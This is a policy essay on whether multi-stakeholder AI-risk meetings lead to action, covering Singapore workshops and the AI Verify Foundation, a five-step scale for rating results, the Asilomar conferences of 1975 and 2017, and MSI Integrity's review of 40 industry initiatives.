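# Multi-stakeholder initiatives on AI risk and their record of turning discussion into action

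## What these meetings are and how to tell whether they achieved anything

A multi-stakeholder initiative on AI risk is a lasting body or process that involves at least two of these four groups: companies, governments, researchers and civil society (non-profit groups outside government and business, such as rights organisations, campaign groups and unions). The groups involved usually have a role in its decisions. Many gatherings on AI risk are looser than this. The broader term "convening" covers any meeting or series of meetings where people from different kinds of organisation discuss a shared problem. For AI, these problems include biased or abusive output, cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape their developers' control.

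These meetings have multiplied since the mid-2010s, partly because no single group can deal with the risks alone. Companies build the most capable systems and know most about them. Governments can make rules, but they and universities struggle to keep pace with company research, as Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore told a forum in December 2024 (summarised by Koh, Norhashim and colleagues in *International AI Coorperation and Governance Forum*). The people affected often belong to neither companies nor governments. Models released in one country also soon spread to other countries.

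### Who convenes, and in what form

Governments hold the largest meetings. *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026) counts four AI summits from Bletchley Park in 2023 to New Delhi in February 2026, all attended by national leaders and technology companies. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, which met in July 2026. Companies have founded their own partnerships, and scientists from rival countries meet privately. Security practitioners, who look for flaws in software, have applied their practice of public testing to AI. Civil-society groups often hold their own meetings because others have left them out. Sarkar notes critics' complaints that the 2025 Paris summit invited very few of these groups. During the New Delhi summit, her research centre and the Global Network Initiative ran a two-day programme for about 500 participants.

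The meetings take a few forms, and Singapore has examples of most of them. A standing partnership has members, staff and a continuing programme. One example is the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in June 2023. According to IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), seven premier members, including IMDA, Google, Microsoft and IBM, steer the development of a free software toolkit for testing AI systems, and more than 60 other organisations joined at the start. A summit is a short, high-level public event that usually ends with a declaration. A closed workshop admits a few dozen invited people and may publish nothing. AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop*, which IMDA co-hosted, drew 52 people to discuss coordination between the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models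 of the day.

The purpose of a drafting process is to produce a text. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that its organisers revised over several rounds of comment. A public exercise gives participants a task to carry out. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had over 350 people from nine countries probe four language models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages in November and December 2024. This was red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws.

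### How meeting is supposed to build trust

Organisers often justify a meeting by the trust it builds, even when it settles nothing. Philosophers treat trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person or organisation being trusted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting others means accepting being vulnerable to them while relying on them to be competent and willing to do a particular thing. People may therefore distrust a trustworthy company or trust one that doesn't deserve it.

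The simplest way for meetings to build trust is to repeat them. The political theorist Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people treat the other party's interests as part of their own because they want to keep the relationship going. His account suits competitors and rival governments, who can seldom count on each other's goodwill. It also implies that a single meeting does little, because the participants have no relationship to protect. The standard objection to Hardin is that wanting to keep a relationship going doesn't make someone trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who treats his staff well for reasons they would find repellent. The objection applies to these meetings too, because a company that wants to be invited back has reason to behave well only where the other participants can see.

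Meetings can also give people a shared vocabulary. Hung (2025) argues in *Breaking Down AI Safety* that the various groups discuss AI safety in fundamentally different ways, so they misread each other and fail to connect their valid concerns. He recommends holding narrow, specialised dialogues alongside the broad ones. For example, campaigners and diplomats usually use "red line" to mean a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid outright, while in a company's risk policy it may mean a result at which the company suspends a release. People can therefore agree that red lines are needed without agreeing on what a red line is.

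Closed meetings can also help people speak candidly. Many follow the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Participants may use the information they receive, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. The Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *A Decade of Collaboration between SNF and Chatham House* says this allows people to speak as individuals and not as official representatives. An engineer can admit that a safety test failed without speaking for her company. But the admission doesn't commit her employer to anything, and nobody outside the room can later hold the company to it.

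That matters because the remaining mechanism is the promise, which is evidence of future conduct only to the extent that breaking it would hurt whoever made it, whether through fines, lost customers or public embarrassment. Most company promises on AI risk are voluntary commitments, which are made publicly and carry no legal penalty if broken. Breaking one mainly damages the company's reputation, and only if somebody notices. Secrecy therefore helps people speak candidly but makes their promises weaker evidence, because it removes the audience that would punish them for going back on their word. An organiser who wants both candour and credible promises probably needs a private discussion followed by a public signature.

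None of these mechanisms guarantees that the trust is deserved. In a lecture on auditing (Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*), the philosopher Onora O'Neill said that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, and that misplaced trust is useful to people who want to dupe others. REF's *O'Neill 1* summarises her advice as looking for evidence of competence, honesty and reliability in the specific matter at hand. Park (2025), in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI*, argues that convenings between companies and the public should not demand "unearned trust" as a condition of taking part. Park, who works at the Partnership on AI, warns that participants may otherwise waste their effort on advice nobody uses, or help a harmful product appear to benefit the public.

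Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, went further in October 2026, calling trust "hard infrastructure" and asking for minimum testing standards, certified independent auditors and organised sharing of incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Some philosophers would answer that the more one party monitors another, the less it trusts them. On that view, Gill wants reliance backed by checks rather than trust. This is arguably better for severe risks, so cordial meetings count for little in what follows unless somebody's conduct changed.

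### Awareness-raising and solution-building

Awareness-raising aims to change what people know or pay attention to, without settling who must do what. Solution-building aims to get a named party to take up a specified action, tool, standard or rule. Organisers tend to describe their events as solution-building, so their descriptions are a poor guide. A better test is whether, by the end, the meeting has named a party, specified an action, set a date and provided a way to check. A meeting that does all four has at least begun to build a solution, while one that does none of them has at most raised awareness.

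In September 2026, more than 20 national leaders signed a statement on frontier AI. It called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. It also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution. The requested action is fairly specific, but CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported no deadline and no company that had agreed to comply, and states could easily satisfy a request to "explore" an institution. The statement raised awareness at a very high political level.

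In October, by contrast, the AI company Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), pledging technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security. That is more than most signatories to the grander statement had promised. The memorandum names both parties, and the action is reasonably clear. But the Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* mentioned neither a timetable nor any way for outsiders to see the results, so the memorandum meets about half the test.

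Raising awareness can still be a legitimate aim. When people do not yet understand a problem, an early rule may address the wrong thing, and agreeing on what nobody knows is more useful. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a paper with many authors, openly takes this approach. It maps unsolved problems without proposing specific solutions, and identifies who is best placed to work on each so that researchers do not duplicate one another's efforts. Raising awareness also comes first when the people who would have to act have never heard of the danger, or when those who suffer from it have had no say in how others describe it.

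The defence is weaker once the knowledge exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes the science of keeping child sexual abuse material out of AI systems as comparatively mature but held back by limited standardisation and adoption. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. For such a problem, a meeting that gets a company to install a filter by a given month is much more useful than another meeting to draw attention to it. Chesterman was referring to this sort of gap when he told the 2024 forum that discussions of AI governance are too often "shallow", with plenty of principles but too little detail that anyone could act on.

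### A five-step scale for results

The test above applies on the day a meeting ends. To track what happened afterwards, later sections place the cases on a five-step scale. The scale is this reference's own. No institution has endorsed it, and other authors divide the subject differently.

| Step | What has happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | People from different kinds of organisation met and talked about the problem | An agenda, a list of participants or a credible account of the meeting |
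| Document | Organisers or participants published a text, such as a readout, declaration, research agenda or set of promises | The text, and a record of who wrote it and who endorsed it |
| Adoption | A named company, government or standards body took the content into its own policy, law, budget or product | That body's own dated text or decision, with content that matches the earlier document |
| Checked practice | An organisation changed what it does, and someone outside it confirmed the change | An audit, a regulator's finding or an independent test |
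| Effect on harm | The harm became rarer or less severe | Incident figures or other measurements from before and after, preferably with a comparison group |

A voluntary commitment on frontier AI can lead to a document, adoption or checked practice. When a company signs the commitment at a summit, the result is a document. Adoption follows if the company publishes a frontier safety framework, which is its own policy on how it tests its strongest models for severe risks and what it does when they reach set thresholds. It becomes checked practice when an outsider confirms that the company ran the tests and acted on the results. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but their effectiveness in practice "remains uncertain", according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

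A convening may reach different steps with different proposals, so it is fairer to rate each proposal than to give the whole event a single rating. The scale is also biased because it counts only what someone can show. It will underrate a private conversation that led an executive to delay a release without ever telling anyone. There is no good remedy for this, because crediting influence that no one can show would mean crediting every convening that claims it.

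### The attribution problem

Suppose a company attends a workshop and tightens its safety policy six months later. The workshop may have had nothing to do with the change. Attribution means showing that a change would not have happened without the meeting.

It is hard to tell whether these meetings change what companies do, mainly because attendance is usually voluntary. A company that sends safety staff to a meeting on risk probably already has a budget for them and some intention of listening to them. If the companies that attend later behave better than those that stay away, they may simply have been more careful from the start. Governments raise a similar problem, because officials often use a meeting to announce plans that their ministries have already approved. Gill called for independent testing on 13 October 2026, the opening day of Singapore International Cyber Week, and Anthropic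 and the Singapore government announced their memorandum on the sidelines the next day. Such an agreement takes more than a day to negotiate, but a list of the conference's outcomes would make it look like a result of Gill's call.

Conveners also write most of the reports on their own success. Staff of IMDA, whose government organised the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus, wrote in *Strengthening global AI safety* that the document "holds particular significance globally". They may be right, but they were unlikely to write otherwise about their own government's work. The same caution applies to claims about Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries that aim to inform official diplomacy. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits their consensus statements with informing later official negotiations. A negotiator's testimony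 would help test this, as would a phrase that appeared first in the experts' statement and later in a government draft.

Evidence of that kind is sometimes available. A body that adopts a measure may cite the meeting, or researchers may be able to compare a company that attended with a similar one that did not. But citations can be a courtesy, and no two AI companies are very similar. Most AI initiatives are also less than ten years old, whereas those in other industries have existed long enough for outsiders to study many of them.

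### A worked example: the Singapore workshop of December 2024

On 3 December 2024, the AI Verify Foundation and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, held a closed workshop in Singapore on testing and evaluating AI systems. It ran alongside the forum at which Chesterman spoke. Over 20 researchers and professionals from more than six countries heard presentations on how different jurisdictions test for safety, then split into small groups to discuss how to identify, measure, mitigate and monitor risks. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule. Concordia AI later published a short summary of the discussion, cautioning that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it.

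According to the readout, companies and risk assessment bodies should develop thresholds that trigger stronger safety measures. Researchers in different countries should jointly build open sets of tests, and would benefit from a formal research agenda, perhaps with prizes. Some participants wanted early warning systems with coordinated red-teaming. Others considered letting only vetted users access models with sensitive biological knowledge. The group worried that harsh penalties would make companies hide incidents instead of reporting them, and suggested rewards such as certification or easier access to capital. It also judged that formal testing standards might be premature, which is a legitimate reason for a meeting to stop short of solutions.

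The proposals do poorly on the four-part test. "AI companies" is a category, not a named party, and none of the proposals has a date or a way to check whether anyone carried it out. The workshop was therefore awareness-raising. On the five-step scale, it got as far as producing a document, which no participant signed.

Several later developments resemble what the participants asked for, but there is little reason to credit the workshop with the thresholds or the joint testing. Sixteen AI developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts, and companies went on to publish frameworks with capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that some were already comparing their models with preset thresholds by June of that year, so the workshop endorsed an idea that companies were already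 adopting. In February 2025 Singapore announced a joint testing report with Japan and the results of its red-teaming challenge, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025). That was only two months after the workshop, and the challenge had begun before it.

The research agenda is a closer match, since a meeting in the same city less than five months later produced the Singapore Consensus of 2025. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* does not list the December workshop among the earlier work it drew on, which includes the International AI Safety Report and research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. For early warning, Concordia AI now runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and launched its second version in July 2026, according to its *AI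 Safety in China*. The platform is a working tool with a named owner, but it is the workshop organiser's own project, so it is weak evidence that the workshop led anyone else to act. Incident reporting has advanced least. Nearly two years after the workshop, Singapore's prime minister was still suggesting that interested countries might begin with a pilot, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

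The workshop may have helped build working relationships. Concordia AI later gathered people in Singapore, with IMDA's support, to discuss what the Consensus had missed (Concordia AI's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*), and by 2026 staff of both organisations sat on its secretariat, according to the contributor list in Bengio and colleagues. At the forum in December 2024, Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, had chaired a panel that included the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.AI. In November 2026 the two organisations published a joint guide to managing the risks of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The workshop's readout had described managing these risks as an open problem.

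This is an example of the repeated contact Hardin describes, but it does not show that the meetings led to any action. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) thank by name the participants of two 2026 workshops, one in Paris and one in Shanghai. They do not mention the Singapore workshop. They also describe how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then access widened, and Z.AI released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. The guide cannot have caused this staged release, which came before it.

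The Singapore workshop would reach the level of adoption if a company, regulator or safety institute wrote one of its proposals into a policy, and a drafter or a citation connected the two. Checked practice would also require an outsider to confirm that the organisation followed the policy, for instance that a developer withheld a model's weights until the tests were complete. An effect on harm would further require evidence that criminals misused the model less than a comparable one that its developer had released all at once.

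## The Asilomar conferences of 1975 and 2017

In February 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Within sixteen months, their recommendations had become binding conditions for most American research on recombinant DNA. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, hosted a meeting at Asilomar where AI researchers and executives endorsed 23 principles for their own field. Nearly ten years later, no AI company has to follow the principles.

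### The moratorium of 1974

Alarm about recombinant DNA began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, who was building molecules that included tumour genes from a virus called SV40. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor worried that the molecules could endanger laboratory workers if they got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists often use and that also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a working antibiotic-resistance gene. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and its president asked Berg for help.

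Berg and ten colleagues replied with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1974), a letter published in the journal *Science* on 26 July. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk.

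The request specified the experiments, a rough end date and a body to take over, but it included no way to check who complied. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium, which presumably means that nobody heard of a breach. The pause was probably easy to honour because it was short and covered only part of a very new field.

### Who attended, and what they agreed

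The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. Time's *Doomsday* counted 134 scientists, which fits these figures if the journalists are excluded, although later histories give slightly different numbers. The organisers invited people the session chairs had picked, people who were doing or planning the research, and experts with relevant knowledge. They limited attendance to encourage frank discussion and did not seek official government representatives. A few lawyers came. The criteria left no obvious place for people who lived near the laboratories or for environmental groups.

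Much of the work took place before the final debate. Small groups of specialists wrote papers in advance, and during breaks some participants designed weakened bacteria that would be safer to use. At the end of the third day the organisers drafted a statement. Participants argued over it section by section on the last day and voted on the amended proposals by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most research could resume if scientists contained the organisms properly.

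The main idea of the 1975 conference was to match precautions to estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, each adding to the one before, and identified experiments that nobody should attempt yet.

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
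| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, reduced air pressure in the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
| High | Work that could produce an organism severely harmful to people or ecosystems | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste |
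| Deferred | Work with highly dangerous pathogens or toxin genes, or with more than 10 litres of culture that could make harmful products | None available was good enough |

The scientists expected to revise these assignments as they learned more. In the meantime they relied on two kinds of barrier, the room itself and the use of bacteria that would probably die outside it.

The participants did not settle who would check that scientists followed the proposals. The draft contained a section on monitoring, but they never discussed it, and the organisers moved a possible monitoring scheme to an appendix. The final statement only urged individual scientists to use the proposals as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes. If nothing more had happened, the conference would have reached only the second step of the scale, a document.

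### How the recommendations became rules

An NIH advisory committee then debated three versions of the guidelines, and a second committee, with added consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, reviewed the balance between safety and research. NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They took effect that day for NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded, and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH (1976). The agency sent them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. Fredrickson also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they had used.

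The guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding the bacteria to animals to verify this.

The guidelines were not law, and at first they bound only research funded by NIH, which could withhold money from projects that did not comply. But NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Other federal agencies soon agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The Food and Drug Administration and other regulators made the few private laboratories comply too, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Canada and several western European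 countries also agreed to follow the guidelines.

The 1975 conference is a clear case of adoption, and the link is unusually well documented. The 1974 letter asked NIH for a committee and guidelines, and NIH's announcement traced its rules to the letter and the conference. It is harder to say whether the conference led to practice that outsiders checked. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes how NIH's advisory committee had come to share oversight with local bodies by 1983. But the revised guidelines of 1979 had moved interpretation and enforcement to the researchers' own institutions.

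It is nearly impossible to show that the 1975 conference reduced harm. The National Library of Medicine notes that no recombinant DNA experiment has accidentally produced a new epidemic in three decades. But there may have been little harm to prevent, since scientists concluded within a few years that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules for work with *E. coli*.

### Was the 1975 agenda too narrow?

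Looking back after 25 years, The Scientist described the participants at the 1975 conference as an "elite group". Many of them wanted to do the experiments they were judging. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff raised a related objection to the regulation that followed, arguing that an agency could not properly regulate research it also funded. The funding that created this conflict of interest also gave NIH its power to enforce the rules.

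The programme was also narrow. Four of its five subjects were scientific, the fifth covered ethical and legal concerns, and none dealt with biological weapons. Containment protects people from accidents, but it does little against a government or group that intends to release a pathogen. The participants deferred work on dangerous pathogens and toxins only because they thought existing laboratories could not contain them.

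The public soon raised its own concerns. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings on research at local universities and created a committee to inspect containment. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to delay the research until NIH had assessed its environmental impact. Other opponents thought it wrong to manipulate DNA at all. Berg himself sounded unsure by March 1977, when he told a television interviewer that calling for the pause had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would say if he had to choose again, according to Distillations.

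Defenders of the conference reply that its narrow scope made agreement possible. The participants had four days to decide which precautions suited which experiments, a question they knew how to answer. They could not have settled the ethics of altering life or the control of weapons in that time, and if they had tried, they might have left with no statement at all. The record of Congress supports this argument. Its members took up the wider dispute and introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but passed none of them.

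The reply explains the 1975 agreement better than it justifies leaving people out afterwards. Fredrickson estimated that mediating the controversy took between a third and half of his working time from 1976 to 1978. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had NIH add lay members to its advisory committee. Fredrickson accepted them reluctantly, then came to think they eased the political tension. A narrow first meeting followed by a broader body seems to have worked fairly well for laboratory safety, though neither dealt with weapons.

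### Puerto Rico, 2015: a letter and a budget

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The scientific organisers included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company, and researchers from Google, Microsoft and several universities. Participants discussed law, the economy, when human-level AI might arrive and what could follow. Unlike the biologists of 1975, the organisers admitted no journalists, and the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

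The public result was an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later reached 11,251. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Jen-Hsun Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Signing required little of them, because the letter recommended a field of research and did not ask any company to change its products.

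The conference did attract money. Elon Musk, who had spoken there, pledged $10 million and said he was responding to the leading researchers who had called AI safety important. In July 2015 FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Of this, $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and the rest from Musk. FLI kept about $4 million of his pledge for later projects. The largest planned grants included $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run, while a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" received $136,000 (Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*).

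The grants are the most concrete result of FLI's two meetings. Musk named the letter as his reason for donating, and FLI named the recipients, the amounts and a grant period of up to three years. But Musk had already voiced concern about AI, so he might have funded such research anyway. A private donor's funding also doesn't quite fit the scale's definition of adoption, since no AI company or government changed its own policy.

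### How participants chose the 23 principles

Many of the people who would lead the AI industry attended the 2017 meeting. It had about 150 participants, according to IIIM (2017), an Icelandic AI institute whose director took part. They included Musk, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) also lists Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and two OpenAI staff members, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found its rival Anthropic.

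The organisers compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage AI from existing reports. They reduced the list to draft principles, which they revised after surveying the attendees before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups suggested changes and sometimes wrote competing versions. The organisers then surveyed all participants on each version and kept only those that at least 90% supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

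Such a high threshold favours wording that hardly anyone has a reason to reject. A little over a tenth of participants could remove a principle in 2017, whereas in 1975 a majority could outvote scientists who disliked a particular restriction. The final 23 principles cover research, ethics and longer-term issues, mostly in a sentence each, and include no deadlines, tests or penalties. The organisers hoped the principles would provide "aspirational goals", according to the Future of Life Institute's *January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

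The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now has 5,720 signatures. An earlier breakdown on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 people from outside the field. Hassabis, Google's Jeff Dean, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Hawking and Musk all signed as individuals. Some had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that people should not assume an upper limit on AI's abilities, but worried that this principle would distract from job losses and terrorism.

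On 30 August 2018 California's legislature adopted ACR 215, a resolution that endorsed the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy (CalMatters, *ACR 215*, 2018). It passed the Senate unanimously. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the endorsement historic but conceded that the principles created no enforceable policies. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, said the endorsement would help reinforce California's competitive edge, a goal in tension with the principles' warning against racing. In August 2023 the Assembly voted 74–0 for a nearly identical resolution, and the last step CalMatters (2023) lists is its referral to a Senate committee. The legislature could have written the principles into law but only endorsed them.

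### Two principles, followed to 2026

Principle 5 states that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". By March 2023 FLI itself thought this was not happening. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, quoted another Asilomar principle and described AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". The signatories, including Musk and Bengio, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading laboratories continued.

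Companies have cooperated since 2017, for example through the Partnership on AI and the safety commitments they signed in Seoul, but neither is good evidence that Principle 5 changed anyone's behaviour. The Partnership predates the principles, and the Seoul commitments came out of a government summit seven years after them.

The problem remained in July 2026, after Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had detected an intrusion that OpenAI later connected to its own internal testing. After the intrusion, the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public statement on the subject that month, including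 Amodei and Clark, who had both been at Asilomar.

Principle 18 reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It followed a 2015 open letter in which researchers advocated a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, *Summer 2015 Newsletter*, 2015). According to the Future of Life Institute, it organised a firmer pledge in 2018, whose signatories agreed that nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine.

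Companies have since taken different positions on military uses of AI. Google revised its own principles in February 2025, dropping a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar text, co-wrote the announcement. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, although another court had found a parallel one unconstitutional. When the government gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February 2026, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, argued that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

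Governments have not agreed on a ban either. The Future of Life Institute reported that in late September 2026, eleven years after the researchers' letter, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that November. Anthropic's stance resembles Principle 18, but Amodei's presence at Asilomar does not show that the meeting led to that stance.

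### Who could make participants comply

After the 1975 conference, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants from laboratories that ignored them. It funded most of the research and had helped pay for the conference through its National Cancer Institute. Careful biologists also had less reason to fear losing to careless ones, since the same rules applied to both.

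Nobody in 2017 could enforce the Asilomar principles across the field. Executives such as Hassabis could influence their own companies but not bind competitors. FLI had some leverage over the 37 teams it funded, but most of the money went to researchers outside the large companies, which could pay for their own work. The main penalty for ignoring the principles was public embarrassment, and their wording was so general that a company could usually argue it had complied.

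The 1974 moratorium complicates this comparison, because scientists followed it before NIH had any rules to enforce. It suggests that a voluntary pause can hold for a few months when a small field expects a decision soon. The pause FLI requested in 2023 was also short, but it would have cost competing companies far more.

Governments could now take NIH's role by making safety rules a condition of selling or training powerful models. But a single government would reach only part of the industry, and many people in the United States believe that pausing would give China an advantage. Fortune reports that some experts therefore favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with limits on both sides and a way to verify them.

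## What forty multi-stakeholder initiatives in other industries achieved

The biologists of 1975 had a funder that could enforce their agreement. Companies that bought crops, minerals and clothes from poorer countries mostly faced no such authority, so from the 1990s they and campaign groups began writing standards together and devising their own ways to check compliance. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines 40 of these initiatives and concludes that they failed to protect people from corporate abuse.

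MSI Integrity is a non-profit that grew out of work at Harvard Law School in 2010. Campaign groups and government officials wanted somebody independent to find out whether multi-stakeholder initiatives worked, according to *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Over the next decade its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, read more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies, observed meetings, and hosted or joined almost 50 events.

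All 40 initiatives have a governing body drawn from several groups, an international standard that affects human rights, and a way to assure the public that members comply, such as audits or a complaints procedure. They include Fairtrade International and the Forest Stewardship Council. Two-thirds work in farming, forestry, fishing, mining or energy, and only one, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), is specific to technology. The 40 had a better chance than most AI convenings of producing verified changes in practice, because few AI convenings have any way to check compliance.

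### The six findings

The first finding is that these initiatives became influential. Governments and large campaign groups backed them as a compromise between binding rules and no rules. More than 10,000 companies joined, including 13 of the world's 20 largest by revenue, and 16 of the 23 national plans on business and human rights mentioned such initiatives. MSI Integrity thinks their influence has peaked, because some civil-society groups have left and gone back to campaigning for laws.

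Of the initiatives that disclose who sits on their main decision-making body, 98% have both industry and civil-society members. Only 13% include people from the affected populations, such as farm workers or residents near a mine, and those people never hold a majority. Organisers instead rely on civil-society groups to stand up to the companies. But these groups have less money and fewer staff, and they usually need company votes to pass a reform. A company that opposes a change can often drag out the process until the civil-society groups run short of resources.

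The standards are often weaker than they sound. Over three-quarters of the initiatives use a word like "fair" or "sustainable" in their name or mission. Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives, more than half mention a living or fair wage, but only one requires employers to pay a living wage within a fixed time. Only two of the eight recognise that buyers must purchase responsibly, even though a brand that insists on very low prices and short deadlines can push its suppliers into the abuses the standard forbids.

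Monitoring was poor too. Most of the initiatives do not require unannounced audits. Auditors had inspected some factories that later collapsed or caught fire. None of the ten oldest or ten newest initiatives had monitoring procedures that dealt with the full range of problems workers face in reporting abuse, such as reprisals or the lack of an independent interpreter. Only half of the initiatives that monitor compliance publish their reports online. Of the 18 that can discipline members, 11 list those they have suspended or expelled.

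People who suffer harm have little chance of a remedy. Almost a third of the initiatives have no complaints procedure of their own. Of the 27 that do, seven disclose the outcomes of individual complaints, and three require that victims be consulted when a remedy is chosen.

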